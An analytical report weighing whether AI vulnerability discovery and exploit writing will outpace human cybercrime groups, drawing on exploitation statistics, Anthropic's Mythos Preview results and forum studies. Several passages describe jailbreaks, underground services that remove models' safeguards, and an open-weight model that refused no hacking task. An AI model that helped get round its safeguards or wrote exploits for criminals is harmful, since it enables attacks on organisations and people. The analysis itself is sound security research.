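# AI-enabled cybercrime at scale: would automated vulnerability discovery and exploit writing outpace human criminal groups?

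## How cybercrime works and what it would mean to outpace it

Cybercrime is crime that people commit through computers and networks. Its two main forms are breaking into computer systems, usually to steal data or extort the owner, and fraud, in which criminals trick victims into handing over money or passwords. For most of its history, people did the skilled work of finding weaknesses in programs, working out how to use them and writing the malicious software by hand. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work. Agents, which are language models that use software tools and react to the results to complete tasks in many steps, can do it with little supervision. Researchers agree that criminals use these systems but disagree about how much difference this makes. Some expect automated attacks to overtake anything human gangs can do.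 Others think that a shortage of exploits never limited the gangs, or that AI will mainly help already skilled groups use publicly known flaws faster.

### One flaw, from discovery to ransom

Suppose a small company sells a program that clinics use to share X-ray images with their patients. Patients are supposed to log in before opening an image, but because of a programming mistake, one page skips the check. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend to allow. It may do no harm for years, until somebody notices it and writes a short program that uses the unguarded page to copy every file on a clinic's server. That program is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. If the intruder also leaves behind a program that locks the clinic's files until the clinic pays, that second program is ransomware,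 a type of malware, the general word for software written to do harm. Exploits and malware do different jobs, so a criminal who has already bought a receptionist's password needs the malware but not the exploit.

Now suppose the company learns of the slip in March, fixes it and sends customers the fix as an update, or patch. The flaw also gets a number in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. If criminals were already using the flaw in February, before the patch was public, it was a zero-day. If a clinic still hasn't installed the patch in June, the flaw on its server is an n-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed and patched but remains open on systems that nobody has updated. The time to exploit is the time between disclosure and the first known use in an attack, which is zero or negative for a zero-day.

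N-days are usually the easier target, because the patch shows attackers where to look. In December 2025 a severe flaw became public in React Server Components, a widely used kit for building websites. The code was open, so anyone could read the fix. Condon, Baines and Black (2026), in *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, counted 236 valid public exploits for it by the end of that month, more than for any other vulnerability on record. (VulnCheck is a company that tracks which flaws attackers use.)

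Many people use "zero-day" loosely, for any flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Counts of exploited zero-days are stricter and include only flaws that attackers used before the maker knew about them. They leave out any flaw that a researcher or an AI model finds and reports before an attacker uses it, however dangerous it is.

### Who does what

Few cybercriminals carry out a whole attack themselves. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of online crime, gives a fairly full picture of the specialists involved.

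Access brokers break into networks and sell the access to others. Much of what they sell comes from infostealers, malware that collects the passwords saved on an infected computer. Ransomware suppliers write and maintain the ransomware, host the websites where stolen data appears if a victim refuses to pay, and often provide negotiators and money laundering. Their customers, called affiliates, break into the victim's systems or buy access from a broker, copy the data, run the ransomware and give the supplier a share of the ransom. Some suppliers accept almost anyone who signs up, while others recruit selectively. A few closed groups, of which Cl0p is the best known, develop their own tools and carry out the attacks themselves.

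Qilin, a dominant ransomware supplier in 2025, lets affiliates keep 80 to 85 per cent of each ransom, according to Europol. That share is among the highest on the market and partly reflects competition for affiliates, but it also suggests that the ransomware itself is not scarce. Access to the September 2025 version of LockBit, a once-dominant rival, cost about 500 dollars, and another supplier, DragonForce, assembles its product from code that leaked from two older gangs.

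The median time between a broker's first intrusion and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). SecurityWeek reports an explanation from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In many cases, the broker now installs the second group's malware directly through an automated process, instead of advertising the access on a forum and waiting for a buyer. This thousandfold speed-up can be explained without language models, and it affects only one step of the attack. The second group still has to find the valuable data, spread through the network and make somebody pay.

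Fraud has its own division of labour. Call-centre staff work from scripts, others place false advertisements to attract victims, and suppliers rent out telephone numbers and accounts. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who ran a "SIM farm" of about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards. According to Europol, their customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. The operation reached this scale using cheap hardware, without finding any software flaws.

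Both branches end with laundering, which an exploit does not help with. Ransoms arrive mostly in cryptocurrency, and launderers move the coins rapidly between blockchains or pass them through mixers, services that pool many people's coins so that investigators lose the trail. One mixer, Cryptomixer, mixed more than 1.3 billion euros' worth of Bitcoin between 2016 and its closure in November 2025. At the end of the process, some desks still exchange cryptocurrency for banknotes.

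### Ways in that need no new exploit

The broadest yearly survey of how break-ins begin is the telecoms company Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and draws on police forces, forensic firms and insurers, among others. Among more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, the most common first step was exploiting a vulnerability, at 31 per cent, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Phishing (messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file) accounted for 16 per cent, stolen credentials for 13 per cent, and pretexting, in which the attacker poses as, say, a colleague from the IT desk, for 6 per cent. Exploits were also the most common first step in Mandiant's own cases, at 32 per cent, followed by voice phishing at 11 per cent, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive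 Edition* (2026).

Exploits are the most common first step in a breach, which is a serious concern for anyone worried about automated exploit writing. But that ranking covers only how attacks begin. Verizon's analysts found stolen credentials used at some point in 39 per cent of breaches, according to Passwork, a maker of password software, which cites Verizon's full report.

The other qualification is that an exploited flaw need not be a new one. Condon and colleagues compiled 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, and compared the date of that exploitation with the date on which the flaw entered the CVE catalogue:

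| Time from CVE publication to first known exploitation | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 | 29% |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 | 9% |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 | 26% |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 | 10% |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 | 13% |
| More than 4 years | 111 | 13% |

More than a third of these flaws had been public for over a year before anyone saw an attacker use them. The table also understates the role of old flaws because it leaves out those that attackers began exploiting before 2025 and kept exploiting.

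They can do so because organisations are slow to fix vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, which are the ones an organisation has most reason to fix. In Verizon's data, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a complete fix was 43 days.

Stolen passwords can also remain useful to criminals long after the theft. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* says that 73 per cent of ransomware victims had suffered an infostealer infection or a leak of credentials in the year before the attack, half of them within 95 days of it. SpyCloud, which sells protection against leaked passwords, treats this as proof that credentials taken by infostealers are used in ransomware attacks. They certainly are, but the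 figure is weaker evidence of this than it looks. In the same data, small organisations had a median of seven such leaks a year and larger ones a median of twenty. With leaks that frequent, many organisations would have had one in the three months before any given date.

### What human groups did with new flaws in 2025

Judging whether automation outpaces criminal groups requires a baseline for how fast they worked before it, and 2025 is about the last year that can provide one. Attackers were already using chatbots that year for phishing and to develop tools, but Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research.

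Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) publishes the standard count of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a patch is public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) recorded 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Most of the 2025 zero-days that GTIG could attribute were linked to spyware vendors, which sell phone-hacking tools to governments, or to state espionage groups. GTIG attributed nine to financially motivated groups, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. Only two of the nine were used in operations that reportedly ended in ransomware.

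A single zero-day can expose many organisations. In the summer of 2025, a crew using the Cl0p name exploited one or two unknown flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which large companies use to run their finances and supply chains. Charrier and colleagues date the exploitation to 9 August at the latest, weeks before a patch existed. The crew stole data quietly, then wrote to executives at numerous organisations in late September to demand money. Condon and colleagues cite an estimate that an earlier Cl0p campaign, against the file-transfer program MOVEit in 2023, hit more than 2,700 organisations and exposed data on some 95 million people.

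VulnCheck links 22 zero-days from 2025 to ransomware, while Google attributes only nine to all profit-seeking groups together. Of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, Condon and colleagues linked 39 to ransomware attacks by the end of the year. The 22 zero-days, or 56.4 per cent of those, came to light because attackers were already exploiting them. In 2024, the share was a third of 52. The two counts differ partly because VulnCheck lists a flaw once any ransomware gang has used it, even if another group exploited it first. Its list includes several flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, for instance, although Chinese state-linked groups were among the earliest to exploit them. Google counts only the zero-days it can attribute to a criminal group. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because VulnCheck also describes its 22 as the work of financially motivated attackers. Condon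 and colleagues warn that, with numbers this small, a cluster of related flaws in one product can change the percentage considerably.

Both counts are minimums because they include only what somebody detected, published and attributed, and attribution to ransomware gangs often comes months late. A third of the 39 flaws linked to ransomware still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the gangs using them had either written their own or bought one privately. At least some criminal groups could therefore already get new exploits without much help from AI.

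Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck counted 40,085 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers. By the end of the year, exploit code or details existed for 10,480 of them, and attackers of any kind had used 422, about one per cent of the total. Other trackers report a steeper trend. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. However, Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, found that the time to exploit in VulnCheck's data was much the same in 2024 and 2025, although the share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6 to 29 per cent.

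### Uplift, and five measures of outpacing

Uplift is how much more, or how much faster, someone achieves with AI than they could with other available tools. An affiliate who uses an AI agent to break into a company gains very little if a broker would have sold the same access cheaply. Evidence that criminals use AI therefore does not by itself show uplift, and a model's ability to write an exploit provides less uplift when a free exploit is already online.

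"Outpacing" human groups could mean doing better than they do on any of five measures:

1. Flaws found: how many previously unknown vulnerabilities attackers discover.
2. Time to exploit: how soon after disclosure attackers first use a vulnerability.
3. Victims per operator: how many people or organisations each criminal manages to hit.
4. Share of attempts that succeed: how many of the attacks launched achieve their aim.
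5. Money taken: what the criminals end up with.

Headlines tend to assume that the first of these leads to the last, but each step in between can fail. Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean that attackers use more of them, as the one per cent figure above shows, and if a defender finds a flaw first, the result is a patch.

Faster exploit development produces more victims only to the extent that it lets attackers reach systems that would otherwise have been safe. If the typical organisation takes 43 days to close a serious hole, an attacker who is ready on day one instead of day five has 42 days to attack instead of 38. The extra days help mainly against careful organisations, which patch in the first week. Attacking early also gains nothing if the exploit doesn't work. Within hours of the React disclosure, a Chinese state-linked group, Earth Lamia, was attacking servers with exploits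 from the code-sharing site GitHub. Condon and colleagues tested those exploits and found that every one published in the first couple of days was fake.

Making money from an attack depends on negotiators, launderers and the victim's decision about whether to pay. In Verizon's latest data, ransomware appeared in a larger share of breaches than the year before, but 69 per cent of victims did not pay and the median payment fell.

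Some invented figures show how differently the measures can describe AI's effect on a criminal crew. A crew makes 1,000 attempts a month, of which 2 per cent succeed, so it has 20 victims. Three in ten pay 100,000 dollars each, and the crew takes 600,000 dollars. Then it acquires an AI agent and makes 10,000 attempts a month. The additional targets are less promising and defenders begin to recognise the pattern, so the success rate drops to 0.4 per cent, which makes 40 victims. The same few negotiators now have twice as many victims to deal with, and only two in ten pay. The crew takes 800,000 dollars. Attempts have risen tenfold, victims per operator have doubled, the success rate has fallen by four fifths, and income has risen by a third.

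A fraud gang may also take far more money by writing more persuasive messages, without finding or exploiting any software flaws.

Some of these measures are also easier to observe than others. Researchers can count flaws found in a laboratory, and firms like VulnCheck can roughly date the first exploitation of a vulnerability. The money criminals take is harder to measure because many victims never report what they paid. The share of attempts that succeed is probably the hardest to measure, because most failed attacks leave at most an unread log entry.

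## The case that automation will outpace criminal groups

Writing a working exploit for well-defended software can take an expert weeks, and few people can do it at all. Those who expect automation to overtake criminal groups think this shortage of experts has protected a great deal of badly flawed software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this argument in *Project Glasswing* (2026), when it launched a programme to repair widely used software. It said many flaws last for years because finding and exploiting them "required expertise held by only a few skilled security experts", and that with the latest models the cost, effort and expertise involved "have all dropped dramatically". *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, a July 2026 report by the security firm ThreatDown, concludes that flaws will soon no longer escape attack just because they are difficult to find.

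### When expert labour stops being scarce

A gang with two exploit writers can study two programs at a time, and training a third writer takes years, but someone with a capable model can start a thousand copies of it in an afternoon, limited mainly by cost. This makes it worth searching files that human experts skip because they assume someone has already checked them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers assigned different copies to different files so that they could search nearly every important one.

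Automation also weakens some defences. Many protections in modern software only make exploits slow and tedious to write, and a gang that pays its experts by the week may give up. A model works through the tedious steps quickly. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect protections whose value "comes primarily from friction" to become considerably weaker, while those that impose a hard barrier remain important.

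### What crash-testing misses

Software makers automated part of the search for flaws long before language models existed. One common method, fuzzing, feeds a program millions of random inputs and records which ones make it crash. A crash often means the program has written data to the wrong place in memory, an error that an attacker may be able to use to take control of the machine. Fuzzing doesn't require knowing what the program is for.

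A fuzzer can miss flaws that don't cause a crash. In the clinic's X-ray software, one page fails to check whether the visitor has logged in. A fuzzer can request that page a million times without causing a crash, because the page sends the X-ray exactly as it was programmed to. Spotting the mistake requires knowing that the page was supposed to be private. A programmer would probably infer this from the other pages, all of which check, or from knowing what a clinic is. A language model can make the same inference. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview, the model they were testing, could reliably distinguish what code was meant to do from what it did. The model found several flaws that let a stranger log in without a password or become an administrator.

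Reading the code also helps find flaws that do cause crashes, but only on very unusual inputs. FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, had one that appears only when a single frame is divided into far more pieces than any real video uses. Anthropic says automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

The drawback is that a missing login check is harder to confirm automatically than a crash. Software can detect that a program wrote to the wrong part of memory, but somebody has to judge whether a login page's developer meant to leave a check out. Models therefore have their clearest advantage over older tools on the flaws that are harder to confirm. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because such errors are easy to verify.

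### What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, and Carlini and colleagues write that its hacking skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, without specific training. In about a month of testing, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. Anthropic calls these zero-days, using the term loosely. The cases it could describe publicly vary a good deal in what they would be worth to a criminal:

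| Software | What the flaw allows | Reported cost or time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls | Crashing a machine over the network; the flaw was 27 years old | Under $20,000 for a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg | Crashing the program; probably hard to exploit further; 16 years old | About $10,000 for several hundred runs, which also found other flaws |
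| FreeBSD, another operating system | Taking full control of a file-sharing server from anywhere on the internet; 17 years old | Several hours, with no human help after the first request |
| Linux, two flaws already patched | Turning an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine | Under $1,000 and under $2,000; less than a day each |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than 50 dollars, but the larger figure is the fairer price because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Of the four cases, only FreeBSD would let a ransomware affiliate in from outside. The Linux exploits help an attacker who already has some access to the system. Mythos Preview also found remotely reachable flaws in Linux, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence.

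The most telling result for the labour argument is a smaller one, in which Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. They had access to the company's computers and colleagues, but the model's role was much closer to replacing an expert than to assisting one.

By April, contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by May the model had identified 23,019 candidate flaws in more than a thousand open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 per cent to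 be real and 62.4 per cent to be as serious as claimed.

Most of the findings remained secret because the flaws had not yet been fixed. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let outsiders confirm later that Anthropic had them in April. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic also sells access to the model, so its choice of examples should be treated with caution. But some of the evidence comes from the software's own makers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous model.

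In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities published at 21 large organisations in May was 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but those organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

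Anthropic restricted access to the model to about 50 organisations, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. In May it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. OpenAI was preparing a similarly restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Carlini and colleagues think defenders will gain more from these models than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzing, but that the transition "may be tumultuous".

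### The falling price

A successful ransomware gang can already afford a $20,000 search, and the price is likely to drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, has been falling about five- to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the score.

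These figures come from benchmark questions, and the cost of searching for flaws may not fall at the same rate. If it did fall tenfold a year, the OpenBSD search would cost about $2,000 after one year and $200 after two. At that price, a single affiliate could pay for it out of pocket.

But the falling price applies to a fixed level of ability. By the time a Mythos-class search costs 200 dollars, the makers of important software can also afford it, and may have run it many times. To find flaws they missed, a gang will need a better model, at whatever the best models then cost, or will have to look in the large amount of software that nobody has searched.

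### The six-month forecast

ThreatDown predicted in July 2026 that Mythos-class models were "likely to arrive on criminal marketplaces within six months", or by January 2027. It reasoned that criminal sellers already offered both access to mainstream models with their safeguards bypassed and downloadable models with their refusals removed, and that these products would improve as the underlying models did. It also cited Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that comparable Chinese models would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. ThreatDown sells security products and praises one by name in its report, so it has a commercial interest in predicting a short deadline.

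The Five Eyes governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which have no products to sell, also warned in June that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). But Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace, another security firm, told Sivesind (2026, *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*) that some of the new models' abilities might not live up to early expectations.

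The forecast has held up well for the underlying models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it performed about as well on three simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. The model refused none of the hacking tasks, so a criminal would not have to remove its safeguards. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

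The criminal marketplaces look much less impressive. In December the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), described a study in which the security company Positive Technologies and a group at ITMO University looked at "hacker AI" services. The researchers examined the leaked source code of one service. It had more than 4,000 registered users, of whom about 200 had paid, and it ran a free model from the French company Mistral with instructions to pose as an AI without limits. The advertised virus generator did not exist, and customers were paying for summaries of public articles. ThreatDown seems to have been roughly right about when criminals could get a strong model but less right about where they would get it, since the one they can download for free is better than what this seller offered.

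### From the best model to a gang's model

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from what a laboratory's best model can do to what a criminal group will do with a model it can get. Kimi's results strengthen this inference but don't establish it. AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can work its way through a company's systems, which is a different skill from finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. They also had no human defenders, and AISI warns that success there does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a study of an earlier Kimi version by a company that tests models' hacking skills, found that the best closed models still had a clear advantage in sustaining long operations and adapting to setbacks. Unreliability matters more to a gang than to a laboratory, because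 researchers can rerun a failed test, while a clumsy attempt on a real network can alert the victim.

In other respects, criminals have an easier task than Anthropic. The company has to check each finding, write it up and wait for a volunteer to repair it. A gang needs only one exploitable flaw in software its victims use, and can discard the rest. A working exploit written by its model also proves that the flaw is real.

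Gangs may also be able to rediscover flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed. Five months into Anthropic's programme, VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in the company's public ledger, or 0.8 per cent of all findings, and only 9.8 per cent of findings had reached the software's maintainers. Many of the remaining findings are minor or unconfirmed. But if two models of similar ability tend to find similar mistakes, a gang running Kimi on the same code could find some of the serious ones before they are fixed. This view depends a great deal on how often that would happen, which is unclear.

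Signs of such a shift are harder to find in actual crime than in laboratories. In May, Google's analysts reported what they believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI, and said they had disrupted the campaign before mass use. In October, a run of critical flaws in widely used software led some people to speak of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took this seriously as a sign that the risks had begun to arrive, but thought that much of the activity was people rushing to repair the internet. Newly disclosed flaws are not attacks, and we would expect a surge in them if defenders were using the new models most.

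Google attributed only nine zero-days to profit-seeking groups in 2025. Comparing that with the thousands of flaws Anthropic found overstates automation's lead, because Google's figure counts flaws that criminals were caught using, while Anthropic's counts flaws discovered. Automated discovery would raise Google's count only if gangs decided that new flaws were worth searching for, when old flaws and stolen passwords already get them in.

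## The case that exploits are not what holds cybercrime back

Many criminologists and security economists think gangs have little reason to search for new flaws, because most online crime already runs on tools that criminals rent, copy or download for free. In their view, criminals instead lack victims who will pay, ways to collect the money, partners who won't cheat them and some assurance of staying out of prison. If they are right, few criminals would gain much from a model that writes exploits.

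### Tools were already cheap

The history of Zeus, a program for stealing bank passwords, is a small test of this view. Zeus appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy until its source code leaked and it became free. Most would-be users still couldn't make it work. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, a 2020 study by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes how people who had traded in Zeus began charging customers a monthly fee to configure and maintain the free software for them.

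Better exploits would not have solved the problems described in the same study. The researchers interviewed people who ran booters, services that knock a website or a rival gamer offline for a fee. They spent their days keeping servers running, dealing with customers and finding a new host whenever the old one dropped them. Forum moderators, who check posts and remove spam by hand, often earned around 20 dollars a month. Many people got bored and quit. Competent server managers were scarce, and a booter could lose its reputation quickly when one left.

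*A "sophisticated attack"?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) sorts the people involved in cybercrime by what they know. Very few discover new kinds of attack, and most of them work for universities, security firms or governments. Criminal intruders work through a list of known exploits, trying each on many targets. Other people package exploits into tools. The largest group, whom the paper calls entrepreneurs, buy these tools and do most of the direct harm, often without knowing how the tools work. The phishing kits they use, which are ready-made fake login pages, had barely changed in 15 years.

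One of Collier and Clayton's cases is a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire who copied a gift-voucher website and bought Google adverts that placed his version above the real one. He took about £6,000 in a week. When police arrested him, they found 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000. Both the police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated. Collier and Clayton think nearly everyone gains from that description because it makes victims look less careless, gives police a reason for not catching people, and gives security firms something to sell. Companies' reports of AI-driven attacks deserve suspicion for the same reason.

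The paper allows for exceptions. When someone discloses an easily exploited flaw in very widely used software, as happened with the logging component Log4j in 2021, mass attacks can begin within hours. Automated discovery could make this happen more often. The 22 zero-days that VulnCheck linked to ransomware in 2025 also show that some profit-seeking groups use new exploits. The claim that criminals rely on old tools is therefore strongest for the many small offenders and weaker for the few groups that can extort hundreds of companies at once.

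### Why most people are never attacked

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet, many without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. If poor security were enough to bring on an attack, there should have been many more victims. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that the cost of attacks explains the gap. Some attacks, such as spam, cost almost the same however many people they reach. Others take effort for each victim and are profitable only against the few people whose wealth is both large and visible. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a password from a dog's name. This may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

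In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) defines an attack as profitable when E(G) − C > 0. E(G) is the average gain from all attempts, including failed ones, and C is the cost, which includes finding the victim and turning access into money.

Finding victims is hard because nobody can tell from outside which companies will pay. Suppose one company in 10,000 would fall for an attack and pay, and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. He then needs an outward sign about 500 times as common among companies that would pay as among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Herley cites figures for mammograms, which detect about 94 per cent of cancers and give a false alarm for about 6.5 per cent of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5. An equally accurate sign, applied to a million companies, would pick out 94 of the 100 that would pay, along with some 65,000 that wouldn't.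 The criminal would succeed about once in 700 attempts, too rarely to avoid losing money.

Criminals who have gained access still have to collect the money. Access was not scarce, since at the prices Herley cites, criminals could buy infected computers in rich countries for 10 to 18 cents each. But banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need money mules, people who receive stolen money and send it on irreversibly. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before they start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than of passwords, limits the business.

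Ransomware has since got round much of this. A company's size is easy to look up, and no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. Collier and Clayton describe the gangs' move from extorting individuals to extorting companies as one of the main changes of recent years, and stress that the underlying technology stayed much the same. In *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl apply this history to AI. They argue that criminals usually innovate because an old source of income has closed, and less often because a new technology has appeared. The same history also shows that limits which look permanent can disappear within a few years.

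### What criminals told each other about AI

These arguments mostly predate capable language models. In March 2026, Hughes, Collier and Thomas published *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which they believe is the first study of AI's adoption across whole criminal communities. They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years.

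The researchers searched for terms such as "LLM", "Claude", "prompt" and "vibe coding", and collected the whole of any thread that contained one, so that replies kept their context. This gave them 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. They then dropped every thread begun before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895.

Software sorted these into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, and the AI topics never had more than 100 threads a month. That count is probably too low. When the researchers checked the software against six boards devoted to AI, it had failed to place 43.7 per cent of the threads in any topic. Most of their conclusions rest instead on 3,203 threads that two of them read closely:

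| How the researchers chose the threads | Threads |
|---|---|
| At random, spread across forums and dates | 300 |
| At random, spread across the 122 topics | 300 |
| With a language model that picked out discussions of AI-assisted coding or hacking | 2,603 |

One of the readers also went through more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours on the sites themselves.

About a fifth of the threads the language model picked had nothing to do with the subject, and nearly all its finer labels were wrong. Its selection also made AI coding look much more common on the forums than it was. This bias is reassuring for the main finding, because four fifths of the threads came from the discussions where successes with AI coding were most likely to turn up, and the researchers still found few.

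Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the more dramatic one, which they named the Stand-Alone Complex after a Japanese science-fiction series, AI agents replace most of the specialists a criminal now has to hire, so one person could buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and run it alone. The milder future is vibercrime, named after "vibe coding", or having a chatbot write a program without paying much attention to how the code works. Vibercriminals would need less skill and fewer staff but would run the same frauds and services as before, often on fragile software they didn't understand. The researchers saw traces of both futures and concluded that even "vibercrime" may overstate what had changed by the end of 2025.

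AI made the most difference to schemes that barely count as hacking. People used it to fill blogs that earn advertising money, write e-books, run social media bots and keep up fake romances. Each item earns so little that the operators had automated what they could long before ChatGPT. A typical scheme might bring in a few hundred dollars a week. AI also hurt some of these businesses. Bloggers complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and some romance scammers said they were losing victims to chatbots. A few went back to more personal conversations, which they could charge more for.

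Skilled members said that AI saved them time, mainly on ordinary programming for their day jobs or hobbies. They used it instead of searching the web for error messages, but spent part of the time saved checking its code. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability.

Beginners got little from chatbots. They can use a ready-made script without understanding it, but a program written by a chatbot tends to break in ways they can't diagnose. Many newcomers had also joined to be around other people and learn from them. One member complained that anyone who wanted to talk to a chatbot could do so elsewhere.

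Services sold as "dark AI" attracted plenty of excitement and requests for free access, but hardly any reports of success. When the apparent developers of one such product closed it, they wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", which matches the leaked code of the Russian-language service in the previous section. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports Cynthia Kaiser of the security firm Halcyon describing a surge of AI crime tools on the dark web. The lack of reported success is a reason for caution about that account, because sellers can advertise tools that nobody finds useful.

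Hughes and colleagues were more positive about safeguards than they had expected to be. By late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse, were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Many turned to open-weight models, which were slower and generally worse. The study concluded that safeguards add enough cost and nuisance to hold back large-scale misuse, even though determined people get past them. This finding holds up less well today than the study's others because, since the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, criminals who want to avoid safeguards no longer have to accept a much weaker model, although running a large one still takes expensive hardware.

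The University of Edinburgh's public summary, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, calls the change "an evolution rather than a revolution". The researchers warn that the more pressing danger comes from companies adopting badly secured AI agents, which criminals could attack with little skill. The summary's advice to industry is "don't panic yet", which University of Edinburgh staff pages attribute to Ben Collier, who co-wrote the study.

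From mid-2025, forum members increasingly feared losing their legitimate programming jobs to AI. Hughes and colleagues think layoffs could push skilled developers into crime, which might matter more than anything criminals do with the tools. By June 2026, some criminals also feared losing their illegal work to AI, according to an analysis of forum posts by the security firm Sophos, described in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026). This fear doesn't show that AI has replaced anyone, but it suggests that criminals don't generally believe the tools are useless.

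### What open forums may not show

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. Closed ransomware groups and people who have found a profitable trick have little reason to describe their methods there. A forum member said in 2023 that the few people who succeed at selling AI-generated "influencers" would never want to draw attention to themselves.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the gap but argue that criminals sell almost everything that works, so AI-based tools, guides and services should have begun to appear on the open forums if AI were transforming closed groups. They found no such market, and almost no talk of using agents to set up servers, manage botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or cash out.

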